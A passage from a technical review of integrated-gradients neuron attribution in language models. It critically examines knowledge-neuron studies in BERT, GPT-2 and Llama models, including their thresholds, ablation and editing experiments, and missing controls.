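The requirement also means that a single prompt can't reveal which direction matters if the researcher may choose any axes, because the answer is always the direction of the activation vector itself, as one of the post's authors concedes in the discussion below it. Finding directions that a network uses repeatedly takes many inputs. The post combines each direction's scores across inputs by squaring them, averaging and taking the square root. This keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the combined scores no longer add up to the total.

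In the same discussion, one commenter argued that attributions don't need to be additive and can't sensibly be so, and saw no reason to care about the slope near the baseline. Someone tentatively replied that scores without any such constraint are hardly attributions. Much of the case for IG depends on requiring additivity. One-at-a-time scores violate it, since the two scores of 6 in the product example add up to 12 when the product is only 6, and every uniqueness argument excludes them for that reason. Without additivity, those arguments no longer favour giving each neuron a share of the layer's effect over measuring the effect of removing it.

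## Which neurons does the method find for a fact?

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for the neurons responsible for individual facts in the language model BERT. They concluded that a few neurons per fact control whether the model expresses it. Researchers still use their procedure, but the numbers it produces depend a good deal on its settings.

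### From prompts to a list of neurons

A fact in this study consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. BERT learned to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so a researcher can test a fact by hiding the answer and measuring the probability BERT gives to the right word. Dai and colleagues took their prompts from PARAREL, a dataset of expert-written templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 wordings each. For the manufacturer relation, the wordings include "X is produced by Y" and "X is a product of Y". They dropped relations with fewer than four wordings, which left 34 relations and 27,738 facts.

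For each wording, the researchers computed the 20-step score of every feed-forward neuron in BERT-base-cased, but only at the position of the blank. A neuron that responds to "Ireland" at that word's position is therefore not a candidate, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

They then shortened the list in two steps. For each wording of the fact, they kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score for that wording. From these, they kept the neurons that passed this cut-off for a large enough share of the wordings. The second step is meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular word in a template, because wordings that express the same fact should have few such neurons in common.

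Invented scores for four neurons and four wordings show how the selection works.

| Neuron | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wordings passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3 |
| R | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 |

Neuron P has the highest score for every wording, so the cut-offs are 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. P and Q remain if a neuron must pass for more than half of the wordings, but only P remains if it must pass for more than 80%. Neuron S contributes to the answer under every wording but never passes. The list would leave out even twelve neurons like S, although their total score would be higher than P's.

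Because the cut-off is relative, a wording yields at least one neuron whenever any of its scores is positive. The procedure treats wordings 1 and 4 alike, even though the highest score for wording 4 is only a quarter of that for wording 1.

### How many neurons, and where

In the 2022 conference version of their paper, Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. Pairs of facts shared 1.23 neurons on average when they had the same relation and 0.09 when they had different relations.

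Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold until the average number of neurons was between 2 and 5, so the average of 4.13 had to fall in that range. It is therefore not evidence that BERT keeps a fact in a few neurons rather than a few hundred.

An earlier version of the paper shows how the results change with the settings. It used a cut-off of 0.3 times the highest score, a fixed sharing threshold of 50%, and a sample of 50 facts per relation. The researchers found 5.99 neurons per fact, and setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 37.03%, compared with 29.03% for the 4.13 neurons in the published version. Both results work out to 6% to 7% per neuron. The two versions also tested different facts, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the effect growing as more neurons are included, with no natural point at which to end the list.

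Later studies have applied the score differently. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, uses the same formula with 20 steps and compares the 100 highest-scoring neurons across subsets of its data. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) applies the method to four BERT models and finds 1.2 to 2.5 neurons per stereotyped relation, compared with 5 to 88 when it uses activation instead of the attribution score. These low counts don't establish the paper's conclusion that the models encode bias in sparse, localised subsets of neurons, because a cut-off relative to the highest score returns a short list whenever one or two neurons stand out, even if thousands of others contribute more in total.

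The overlap figures are more informative, since nobody tuned the procedure to produce them. Lists for facts from different relations share an average of 0.09 neurons, so the selected neurons are not general-purpose ones that help BERT fill any blank. But lists for facts from the same relation share an average of 1.23 neurons, about 30% of the average list. If the neurons for Ireland's capital are typical, one of the four is also on the list for France's capital, and that neuron is more plausibly for capitals, or for cities, than for either fact.

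The concentration in the top layers is harder to interpret. It agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that neurons in upper layers respond to topics more often than to single words. It may also come partly from scoring neurons only at the blank. Attention has to carry information about Ireland to that position, and neurons there can't respond to it in layers before it arrives.

### Switching the neurons off and on

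Dai and colleagues tested the selected neurons mainly by intervening on them. They set the activations of all the neurons for a fact to zero, or doubled them, and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. For comparison, they repeated both interventions on neurons selected by activation instead of attribution score.

| Neurons selected by | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
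| Attribution score | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

The large gap between the rows shows that the attribution score finds neurons with far more influence on the answer than a ranking by activation does. It is only weak evidence for integrated gradients in particular, because activation alone is easy to beat. Activation also did poorly in the image network that Dhamdhere and colleagues tested, where gradient times activation did very well. A comparison with gradient times activation, which takes less computation, would have shown whether the 20 steps were worth the extra computation.

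In May 2021, a commenter in an online discussion of the first version of the paper by Dai and colleagues similarly suspected that any reasonable attribution method would have worked. The commenter thought that searching directly for neurons whose removal hurts the answer would probably have worked better. With the formula as printed, the paper's method and the direct search give the same result, because the formula's integral equals the effect of ablation. The direct search needs 331,776 forward passes for a fact with nine wordings, which is practical for a few facts but not for 27,738.

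This also means the test partly repeats the selection. The researchers chose neurons because moving them towards zero lowers the probability of the answer on PARAREL prompts, then set them to zero on PARAREL prompts and found that the probability fell. Some fall was expected. The experiment also shows how far the probability falls when all the selected neurons are set to zero together, and whether the probability of other facts also falls.

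A relative fall of 29% leaves most of the probability in place. If BERT gives "Dublin" 60% before the intervention, that falls to about 43% afterwards, and "Dublin" is probably still the top answer. The commenter made the same point about the first version and added that even a complete failure wouldn't show that the researchers had located the knowledge, since a working model can be fragile. The post's author replied that finding even the first 40% of where a model stores a fact would be progress, but didn't claim that the study had done so.

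The increase after doubling is weaker evidence. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, but it can rise by much more than that, so a change from 1% to 3% counts as a rise of 200%. A few facts to which BERT initially gave very low probabilities could therefore account for much of the average. The commenter also thought the rise fitted rather poorly with the idea that these neurons store facts. Increasing the activations of neurons with a large gradient will make the answer more probable whatever their function, but it is less obvious that a working retrieval mechanism should improve so much when its output is made larger.

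To check for side effects, Dai and colleagues applied the same interventions and measured the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated fact. In the earlier version, that probability fell by 0.39% when they suppressed the neurons and by 0.15% when they doubled them. Dai and colleagues concluded that the neurons were exclusive to their facts. The commenter disagreed, because about six neurons are only 0.02% of the total and a 0.4% loss seemed larger than random neurons would cause. The test had no random neurons as a control, so it is hard to say who was right.

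The comparison was with an unrelated fact, which is the easiest kind to tell apart. A related fact, such as the capital of France or the currency of Ireland, would have been a stricter test of whether the neurons are exclusive to Ireland's capital.

The open-source replication *knowledge neurons* repeated both interventions on a closely related model, BERT-base-uncased. Its results look similar, except that suppression had slightly more effect on unrelated facts. One possible reason, according to its documentation, is that the code chose an unrelated fact with a different PARAREL identifier but didn't check that the relation differed. Some of the "unrelated" prompts may therefore have expressed the same fact.

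### Sentences from the web

Dai and colleagues tested what activates a fact's neurons on sentences they collected with Bing, because testing on the prompts used to select the neurons would have been unfair. In the earlier version of the paper, they collected ten sentences per fact that contained both the subject and the answer, and hid the answer. They collected ten more that contained only the subject, and hid a random word. The neurons' average activation was 0.451 on sentences with both, 0.020 on sentences with only the subject, and −0.018 on randomly chosen sentences.

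The neurons therefore generalise beyond the templates, which they might not have done. But the comparison doesn't separate the fact from the answer word. In the sentences with both subject and answer, the hidden word is always the answer, such as "Dublin", while in the others it can be anything. A neuron that becomes active whenever "Dublin" fits the blank would produce the same pattern, and one that becomes active whenever a city fits would largely produce it too.

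Some individual sentences give better evidence. For each fact, the researchers ranked the ten sentences containing both the subject and the answer by how strongly they activated the fact's neurons. For Azerbaijan and Baku, the top sentence describes Baku as the capital and largest city and has an average activation of 9.40. One of the bottom two is a fragment of a property listing, at 0.64. For the composer Kurt Schwertsik and his birthplace Vienna, two sentences about his birth scored 5.33 and 4.96, while a sentence about his studies at a Viennese academy scored −0.31. All the sentences for a fact have the same hidden answer, so sensitivity to the answer word can't explain these differences in activation.

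That suggests the neurons also respond to the relation. The commenter found this unsurprising because the procedure selects neurons using prompts that combine Azerbaijan, Baku and the idea of a capital, so removing one of the three should lower the activation, whether or not the neurons store anything. These sentences are also the extremes of ten for a few example facts, so they can't show how often the pattern holds.

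### Rewriting facts

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors, using ten facts per relation that BERT already predicted correctly. For each fact, they picked a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. To limit damage to other facts, they discarded neurons that also appeared for 10% or more of the facts with the same relation, and edited about four of those that remained. They added eight times the new answer's embedding (the vector that represents the word at the model's input) to each neuron's output vector and subtracted the old answer's embedding.

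The edit changed BERT's top answer for 48.5% of the facts. The new answer was the intended one for 34.4% of the facts and some other word for the remaining 14.1%. The same edit to the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

The edit succeeded in one case out of three, far more often than it did with random neurons. But it would push the model towards the new word even if the neuron had nothing to do with the fact. As the commenter observed about the first version, adding a word's embedding to the activations at any layer tends to raise that word's probability, so adding it to the output vector of any active neuron should have a similar but cruder effect. Random neurons are a poor test of this explanation because many of them may be nearly inactive on the prompt, and changing the output vector of a nearly inactive neuron has almost no effect.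 A better control would be neurons that are as active as the knowledge neurons but have low attribution scores.

The commenter also objected that the first version gave only three hand-picked examples of the edit correcting a wrong answer, and that the model might already have given the right answer substantial probability in those cases. The later version meets this objection by using random new answers and a control group.

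The researchers measured side effects using perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct words, so higher values mean worse predictions. Editing random neurons raised perplexity by 10.1 on prompts with the same relation and by 4.3 on those with other relations. The researchers describe the damage from editing knowledge neurons as small. They leave open whether BERT can reason with the facts it stores, and so whether an edited fact would carry over to questions that depend on it.

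### Erasing a relation

In a second editing study, Dai and colleagues tried to remove whole relations to protect privacy. They took four relations that often express personal information, found the 20 neurons that appeared most often across each relation's facts, and set those neurons' output vectors to zero.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
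|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1450.0 | 2996.0 (+106.6%) | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 (+36.7%) | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2279.0 | 5202.0 (+128.2%) | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 (+141.2%) | +10.1% |

Erasure clearly affects the erased relation more than the others, although the side effects for work location are not negligible. If the perplexity covers only the hidden answer, a value of 1450 means that BERT gave the correct birthplace an average probability of about 0.07% before the erasure, which reduced it to about 0.03%. The average for occupation was even lower. If so, BERT hardly knew most of these facts before the erasure. It knew citizenship best, at about 3.6%, and the erasure lowered that average only to 2.6%.

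The commenter was unsure whether the first version measured perplexity on only the hidden word or on the whole sentence. If it used the whole sentence, these conversions don't apply. In that version, the researchers also replaced the output vectors with the embedding of BERT's placeholder for unknown words. Accuracy on the erased relation fell by about half, but the commenter worried that the placeholder had damaged the model more broadly. Zeros are a gentler replacement, but the study still has no control for them, such as zeroing 20 neurons that appear often for a different relation.

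### What the wordings have in common

All of these experiments depend on the sharing requirement, which assumes that different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on GPT-2 and two larger text-generating models, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They selected neurons separately for each wording of a fact, pooled them, and computed the proportion that had been selected for at least two wordings. With the method of Dai and colleagues, this proportion fell below a fixed threshold for 44% of facts in GPT-2, 60% in LLaMA2-7b and 84% in LLaMA3-8b. For these facts, the proportion averaged 3% to 4%, so nearly every selected neuron was selected for only one wording.

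The percentages depend on where Chen and colleagues put the threshold. The statistical test they cite for the difference between the two groups adds nothing, because they formed the groups by splitting facts on the same score they then compared. The averages are more informative, and they show that even among the facts Chen and colleagues call consistent, only 16% to 21% of the selected neurons were also selected for a second wording.

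Their editing experiment independently supports this. They erased a fact by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one wording, then asked for the fact in other words. In GPT-2, the erasure carried over with a score of 0.47 (where 1 is best) for consistent facts and 0.09 for inconsistent ones. In LLaMA3-8b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.04. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the scores for inconsistent facts to 0.60 in GPT-2 and 0.40 in LLaMA3-8b, but it also tripled GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary text and doubled LLaMA3-8b's.

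Chen and colleagues conclude that for many facts, the neurons found are specific to the wording of the question rather than to the fact. Noisy scores could also produce low overlap, so they tried to rule this out by repeating the analysis with two other localisation methods. All three methods classified the same 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2 and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. Chen and colleagues didn't test BERT, so the proportion of inconsistent facts there is unknown. But an average of 4.13 neurons per fact is possible even if many facts have no shared neurons, as long as others have more.

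When different wordings of a fact share neurons, those neurons may not be specific to the fact, because the wordings also share the subject, the relation, the answer word and the kind of answer required. For example, the prompts for the capital of France in the documentation of *knowledge neurons* include one about the location of the Eiffel Tower and another about the most populous city in France. These are three different facts with the same answer, so a neuron that scores highly for all of them is better described as a neuron for "Paris".

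In a similar example from the earlier version of the paper, neuron 1122 of layer 10 is listed for both Azerbaijan's capital and Kurt Schwertsik's birthplace. The two facts have different subjects, relations and answers, but both answers are cities.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) found a more severe case of this problem when it applied the attribution method to one layer of a text-generating model. It used 20 prompts, with answers including "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", and eight neurons were each among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts. Comparing wordings probably wouldn't remove them, because neurons that recur across nearly all of these facts will probably recur across the wordings of any one fact too. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, which the paper takes as evidence that they route information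 rather than store it. That result is odd, since removing just one neuron with a positive one-at-a-time score should lower the probability. Either the ranking included neurons with negative scores, or removing 20 together has a very different effect from removing each one alone. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for BERT, where the overlap of 0.09 between relations is evidence that it doesn't.

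A second filter would address the ambiguity directly by discarding neurons that score highly for many wordings of one fact but also score highly when the same wording expresses a different fact, such as "The capital of France is". The developers of *knowledge neurons* list this as a planned improvement. It would remove many of the neurons that facts with the same relation share in the lists of Dai and colleagues.

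## Does the search work in larger, text-generating models?

Dai and colleagues developed their procedure on BERT, which fills a blank in a finished sentence. GPT-2, Llama and similar models write text one token at a time and see only the tokens to the left. The scoring formula is easy to adapt by using the last position of the prompt in place of the blank. The rest of the procedure is harder to adapt because answers can run to several tokens, newer models have gated feed-forward layers, and there are far more neurons to rank. Dai and colleagues also didn't score attention layers, which contribute to the answer.

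### Longer answers, gates and more neurons

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it, and applies integrated gradients to the sum. Tokens that are hard to predict then dominate the score. If the answer is "New Delhi", for example, "New" dominates because "Delhi" is nearly certain after it.

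A sum still requires one fixed wording of the answer. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, avoid this requirement by turning each question into a multiple-choice question and scoring neurons by their effect on the letter of the correct option. The letter is a single token even if the option is a whole sentence. But a neuron can raise the probability of "B" even if it is unrelated to the content of option B.

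In a gated layer, a neuron's activation is a product, $m_i = f_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the output of the gate. Chen, Dejl and Toni move $f_i$ from zero to its actual value and hold $g_i$ fixed, because in their experiments this found better neurons than moving $g_i$. With their definitions, the choice shouldn't matter. Halving either factor halves the product, the rest of the model receives only the product, and at every step

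$$f_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_i} = g_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial g_i} = m_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}.$$

The difference they observed must have another source. They may, for instance, have varied the gate before its nonlinearity.

Llama-2-7B, their main model, has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 neurons, nearly ten times as many as BERT-base. With 16 steps and three prompts per question, the search took an average of 120 seconds on three V100 graphics cards. Using a separate path for each neuron would have required almost 17 million gradient evaluations per question, so they too must have changed many neurons' activations together.

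### Neurons that promote the answer and neurons that activate them

Some researchers consider gradients too expensive at this scale. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give this as a reason for scoring neurons without them. (The objection applies to integrated gradients with many steps, but not to gradient times activation.) They take the residual stream $h$ at the last position, just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and convert it directly into word probabilities with the unembedding. They then add one neuron's output and convert it again. The score is the increase in the log-probability of the answer $w$:

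$$\log p(w \mid h + m_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid h).$$

Yu and Ananiadou compared this score with seven others on GPT2-large and Llama-7B. They used TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and kept those where the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. This left 1,350 questions for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each question and each score, they ablated the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons.

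| Neurons ranked by | Probability of the answer, GPT2-large | Probability of the answer, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (no ablation) | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation × 1/rank of the answer | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1/rank of the answer | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
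| Activation × length of the output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

"Rank" means the answer's position among the words that the neuron's output vector promotes. Removing the neurons found by the five scores that take the answer word into account lowers the answer's probability, while removing those found by the three that ignore it barely changes the probability or raises it. The best three scores perform similarly. None of the eight uses a gradient, a gap that Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer their score to gradient times activation.

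The score also affects where the neurons appear to be. In Llama-7B, scoring neurons by the increase in probability selected only those in layers 23 to 31, while scoring them by the increase in log-probability also selected some from layer 17 onwards. To find out why, Yu and Ananiadou moved the residual stream from its first value to its last in 60 equal steps. The log-probability of the answer rose steadily over the first 40 steps, but the probability rose mainly over the last 20. A neuron in a middle layer adds its output while the probability is still close to zero, so it gets a very low score when measured by the increase in probability. Integrated gradients don't have this bias, because they measure the model's final output whichever layer the neuron is in.

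Converting an unfinished residual stream into words measures only a neuron's direct effect on the answer. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons they find this way value neurons. A neuron that is active at "Ireland" in "The capital of Ireland is" can't be one, because it doesn't write to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. But it may help to activate the value neurons, and they call neurons that do this query neurons. To find them, they compute the dot product of a value neuron's input weights ($k_i$ in the earlier notation) with the outputs of earlier neurons. The larger the product, the more the earlier neuron raises the value neuron's activation. A gradient method would score both kinds of neuron in one pass, provided the researcher scored every position and not only the last.

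Yu and Ananiadou treated attention layers in the same way. Each attention head in Llama-7B computes 128 numbers, and each number scales a fixed output vector, just as a feed-forward activation does, so they call these units attention neurons. Summed over all units, attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers when the answer was a language (6.7 against 2.5 in log-probability) and less when it was a number (2.4 against 6.5). A search limited to feed-forward neurons would therefore miss most of the direct contribution for languages. In the one layer that *Darkness Visible* examined, ablating attention heads lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.4 percentage points, and no other ablation lowered it.

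Ablating 200 attention and 100 feed-forward value neurons per question lowered the probability of the answer by about 99% in both models. Ablating 1,000 query neurons in the early layers lowered it by 95%. Random sets of the same size lowered it by about 0.1% and 1%. The targeted ablations had much larger effects than Dai and colleagues found in BERT, but they also involved many more neurons.

Yu and Ananiadou conclude that many neurons contribute to an answer but a few have a strong effect. For language questions in Llama-7B, the positive scores of all feed-forward neurons add up to 77.4, of which the top 100 account for 6.4. Negative scores cancel nearly all of the positive total, leaving 2.5. Removing a small set of neurons can change the answer, even when other neurons supply most of the positive score, because it upsets a close balance between thousands of small effects.

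Many of the value neurons promote a whole category of words. One in GPT2-large promotes "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland", "Ireland" and other country names. In that model, an average of 83 neurons per answer type were among the top 300 on more than half of the questions, compared with 42 in Llama-7B. Query neurons recurred less often, and most didn't promote any recognisable group of words.

Yu and Ananiadou measured the effect on unrelated questions for attention heads, but not for neurons. In Llama-7B, ablating the top 1% of heads for one answer type lowered the probability of answers of that type by 48% on average, and of semantically unrelated answers by 9%. But ablating the heads for languages, capitals or countries lowered the probability of the other two types by 33% to 61%, about as much as that of the targeted type.

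### Removing neurons that help with every question

Chen, Dejl and Toni tried to remove such general-purpose neurons from their lists. Their method, Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), starts with integrated gradients and Dai and colleagues' cut-off of 0.2 times the highest score. It then multiplies each neuron's score by

$$\log \frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{number of questions that select the neuron} + 1},$$

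which lowers the scores of neurons that many questions select. Search engines use a similar weight to discount common words. The method keeps the top 20 neurons for each question and discards any that more than 30% of questions select. On average, 13 to 15 remain.

The tests of QRNCA used 552 questions from six school subjects and 600 questions about people and organisations in six languages. The answer options were shuffled to vary which letter went with each one. The reported ratio is the average change in the probability of the correct answer, divided by the change for questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect related and unrelated questions equally.

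| Neurons selected by | Subjects, set to zero | Subjects, doubled | Languages, set to zero | Languages, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| QRNCA, keeping common neurons | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| QRNCA | 5.6 | 4.4 | 36.0 | 41.2 |

On the subject questions, the adapted method of Dai and colleagues did no better than chance. The common neurons are a likely reason. One in the last layer promotes "B", another promotes "C", and others promote punctuation or words like "and" and "the". Integrated gradients correctly gives the first two high scores, because these neurons raise the probability of the correct letter, but they do so for any question with that answer.

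A ratio can be high because its numerator is large or because its denominator is tiny, and the rate at which each intervention flipped the model's answers shows which. On the language questions, zeroing QRNCA's neurons flipped 24.8% of answers, compared with 16.0% for the adapted older method. This improvement is moderate compared with the ratio's rise from 1.8 to 36.0, so the filters mostly reduced side effects. On the subject questions, the flip rate was 18.2% for QRNCA and 3.8% for the older method. For random and highly active neurons, it was at most 0.3% on either dataset.

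The high ratios for languages also have a simpler explanation than neurons for individual facts. A neuron that helps the model read Arabic affects every Arabic question and few others. Even if the search selects it for all 100 Arabic questions, that is 17% of the language dataset, well under the 30% limit. The overlap figures are consistent with this explanation, since the neurons for different languages overlapped by 2% to 13%, while those for different school subjects, all in English, overlapped by 35% to 49%. Chen, Dejl and Toni conclude that single neurons store concepts from several subjects, but neurons for reading English exam questions could produce the same overlap.

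### The same fact in two languages

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons associated with the same fact across languages. They used English and Chinese prompts with two multilingual models, m-BERT and the text-generating m-GPT. Their baseline was a neuron's activation on the prompt with one word hidden, rather than zero. They repeated this for each word and added up the scores. Because scores in the two languages differed in size, they set a separate cut-off for each language. They called neurons that passed both cut-offs "language-independent".

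This is a stricter version of comparing several wordings of a fact. The English and Chinese words for "Dublin" are different tokens, so a neuron that only promotes one of them is unlikely to pass both cut-offs. A neuron for cities, or for questions about capitals, could still pass both.

The researchers measured success with a ratio similar to QRNCA's, dividing the effect on the fact by the effect on a fact of another type. They added the ratio for doubling or otherwise strengthening the neurons to the ratio for suppressing them, so neurons that affected every fact equally would score 2. In the cross-language test, they compared changing the shared neurons with changing the neurons found in the other language, and with changing both languages' neurons one after the other.

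| Neurons changed | English, m-BERT | English, m-GPT | Chinese, m-BERT | Chinese, m-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Found in the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Both lists in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The Chinese results support the idea that some neurons are relevant to a fact in both languages. The English results hardly do, since 2.36 and 2.54 are close to the value for neurons with no preference. Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that editing the languages in turn can do worse than editing the shared neurons, but this is true only of the Chinese data. In English, editing in turn scored over 60% higher.

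They also describe these tests as knowledge editing, and give the example of changing Tanzania's capital from Dar es Salaam to Dodoma in all languages at once. The experiments only strengthened or suppressed neurons, however, and didn't insert a new answer. There was no random control, which matters here because ratios can be unstable when the effect on the unrelated fact is small. (The same paper introduces "degenerate" knowledge neurons, which can substitute for one another.)

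### Neurons for truthfulness

Truthfulness isn't tied to a particular answer word the way a fact is, so a neuron that promotes a word should be harder to mistake for one that represents truthfulness. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that represent truthfulness in the feed-forward and attention modules of six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions, and offered the model one true and one false answer to each, labelled A and B in random order. For each neuron, they computed integrated gradients with 20 steps for both letters, and subtracted the false letter's score from the true letter's. A neuron that always promotes "A" gets a positive difference on about half of the questions and a negative one on the rest, so its average difference is close to zero.

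They selected units with a large difference on at least 40% of questions and a positive average in a statistical test, then set those units to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question.

| Model | Units | TruthfulQA, intact | TruthfulQA, random units off | TruthfulQA, truth neurons off | MMLU, intact | MMLU, truth neurons off |
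|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 |

The result for Llama-3.1-8B is remarkable because 37 units are a tiny part of the model. But Li and colleagues tuned the cut-off separately for each model, from 1% to 25% of the maximum, until ablation noticeably changed performance without stopping the model from following instructions. They therefore accepted a list only if ablating it lowered accuracy, and they didn't put the random sets through a similar search. The significance tests compare ten runs that differ in the order of the answers, so they don't measure how much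 the result would vary with other questions.

A more basic problem is that the researchers selected neurons only on questions the model answered correctly, where the true answer is also the one the model prefers. A neuron that strengthens whichever option is ahead would pass every step of the selection, although it has nothing to do with truth. Testing on questions the model gets wrong would distinguish such a neuron from a truth neuron, because it should favour the false answer while a truth neuron should still favour the true one.

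Li and colleagues interpret the losses on MMLU, and similar ones on TriviaQA, as evidence that the neurons represent truthfulness in general. Under QRNCA's ratio, the same losses would count as side effects. OLMo-2-7B started near the 50% guessing rate on TruthfulQA and lost little there, but on MMLU it fell almost to the 25% guessing rate. It is hard to see why neurons for truthfulness would matter so much more on a test of school and professional knowledge than on the test used to identify them. Damage to the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions is at least as likely an explanation, and the study has no random control for MMLU or TriviaQA that might help to rule it out.

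### Whole tasks in recent open models

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) used gradient times activation, the score that takes the least compute. They applied it to seven open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-OSS, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 families, and to seven tasks: three legal tests, mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They averaged each neuron's score over training questions, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero, and measured performance on separate test questions so that they didn't test neurons on the same questions used to select them.

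Performance fell to nearly zero in most cases. On the common-sense test, Qwen3-8B went from 78.8% to 0%. Each question in that test has two options, so a model that had lost only its common sense would still get about half right by guessing. A score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers.

Some intact models had the same problem. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11.2% on the common-sense test before any ablation. Ablating random units raised its score to 38.9%, and even ablating the selected units raised it to 23.1%. Performance after random ablation was higher than the baseline in 19 of the 49 combinations of model and task, in one case by 29 percentage points, although Onami and colleagues describe the two as almost identical. Measured accuracy evidently depends a good deal on whether the model answers in the expected form.

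The comparisons between tasks are more informative. In the two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, ablating the neurons for one task tended to leave performance on the others intact, which general damage can't explain. In the two Qwen3 models, it reduced performance on nearly every task to close to zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B were in between. Ablating their mathematics neurons harmed only mathematics, but ablating most other sets disrupted nearly every task. In Llama-3.1-8B, all seven tasks shared 2,055 of the 5,570 selected units. Once the researchers removed the shared units, ablating the rest harmed only the task they had been selected for, in every model. As with QRNCA, high attribution scores identified task-specific neurons only after a comparison with other tasks.

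### Layers, side effects and controls

The studies disagree about where the important neurons are, partly because their scores measure different things.

| Study | Main location | Random control | Comparison with highly active neurons | Side effects measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Ananiadou | deep layers for value neurons, early and middle layers for query neurons | yes | only in the ten-neuron test | other answer types, for heads only |
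| Chen, Dejl and Toni | middle layers and near the top | yes | yes | questions from other fields |
| Chen, Cao and colleagues | the last one or two layers, for shared neurons | no | no | a fact of another type |
| Li and colleagues | middle layers, with some in later ones | on TruthfulQA only | no | TriviaQA and MMLU, as tests of generalisation |
| Onami and colleagues | varies with the task | yes | no | the six other tasks |

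The first two studies used Llama models with the same number of layers. Yu and Ananiadou's direct score can detect only neurons that promote the answer directly, whereas a gradient can also detect middle-layer neurons that act through later layers. When Chen, Dejl and Toni converted the output vectors of their middle-layer neurons into words, they found no clear meaning, as expected of neurons that don't promote the answer directly. Onami and colleagues suspect that the concentration in middle layers depends on the prompt's format and content and isn't a general property of language models.

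Random neurons are a weak control. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that most feed-forward neurons can be removed without significantly changing a model's predictions, so removing a few at random will rarely matter. The most active neurons are a better control but not a matched one, because they can be far more active than the selected neurons and may suppress the answer. None of the five studies matched its controls to the selected neurons by layer and activation, so some of the large gaps between selected and random neurons may reflect how active the selected neurons were.

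## Do image classifiers have neurons for general concepts such as "animal"?

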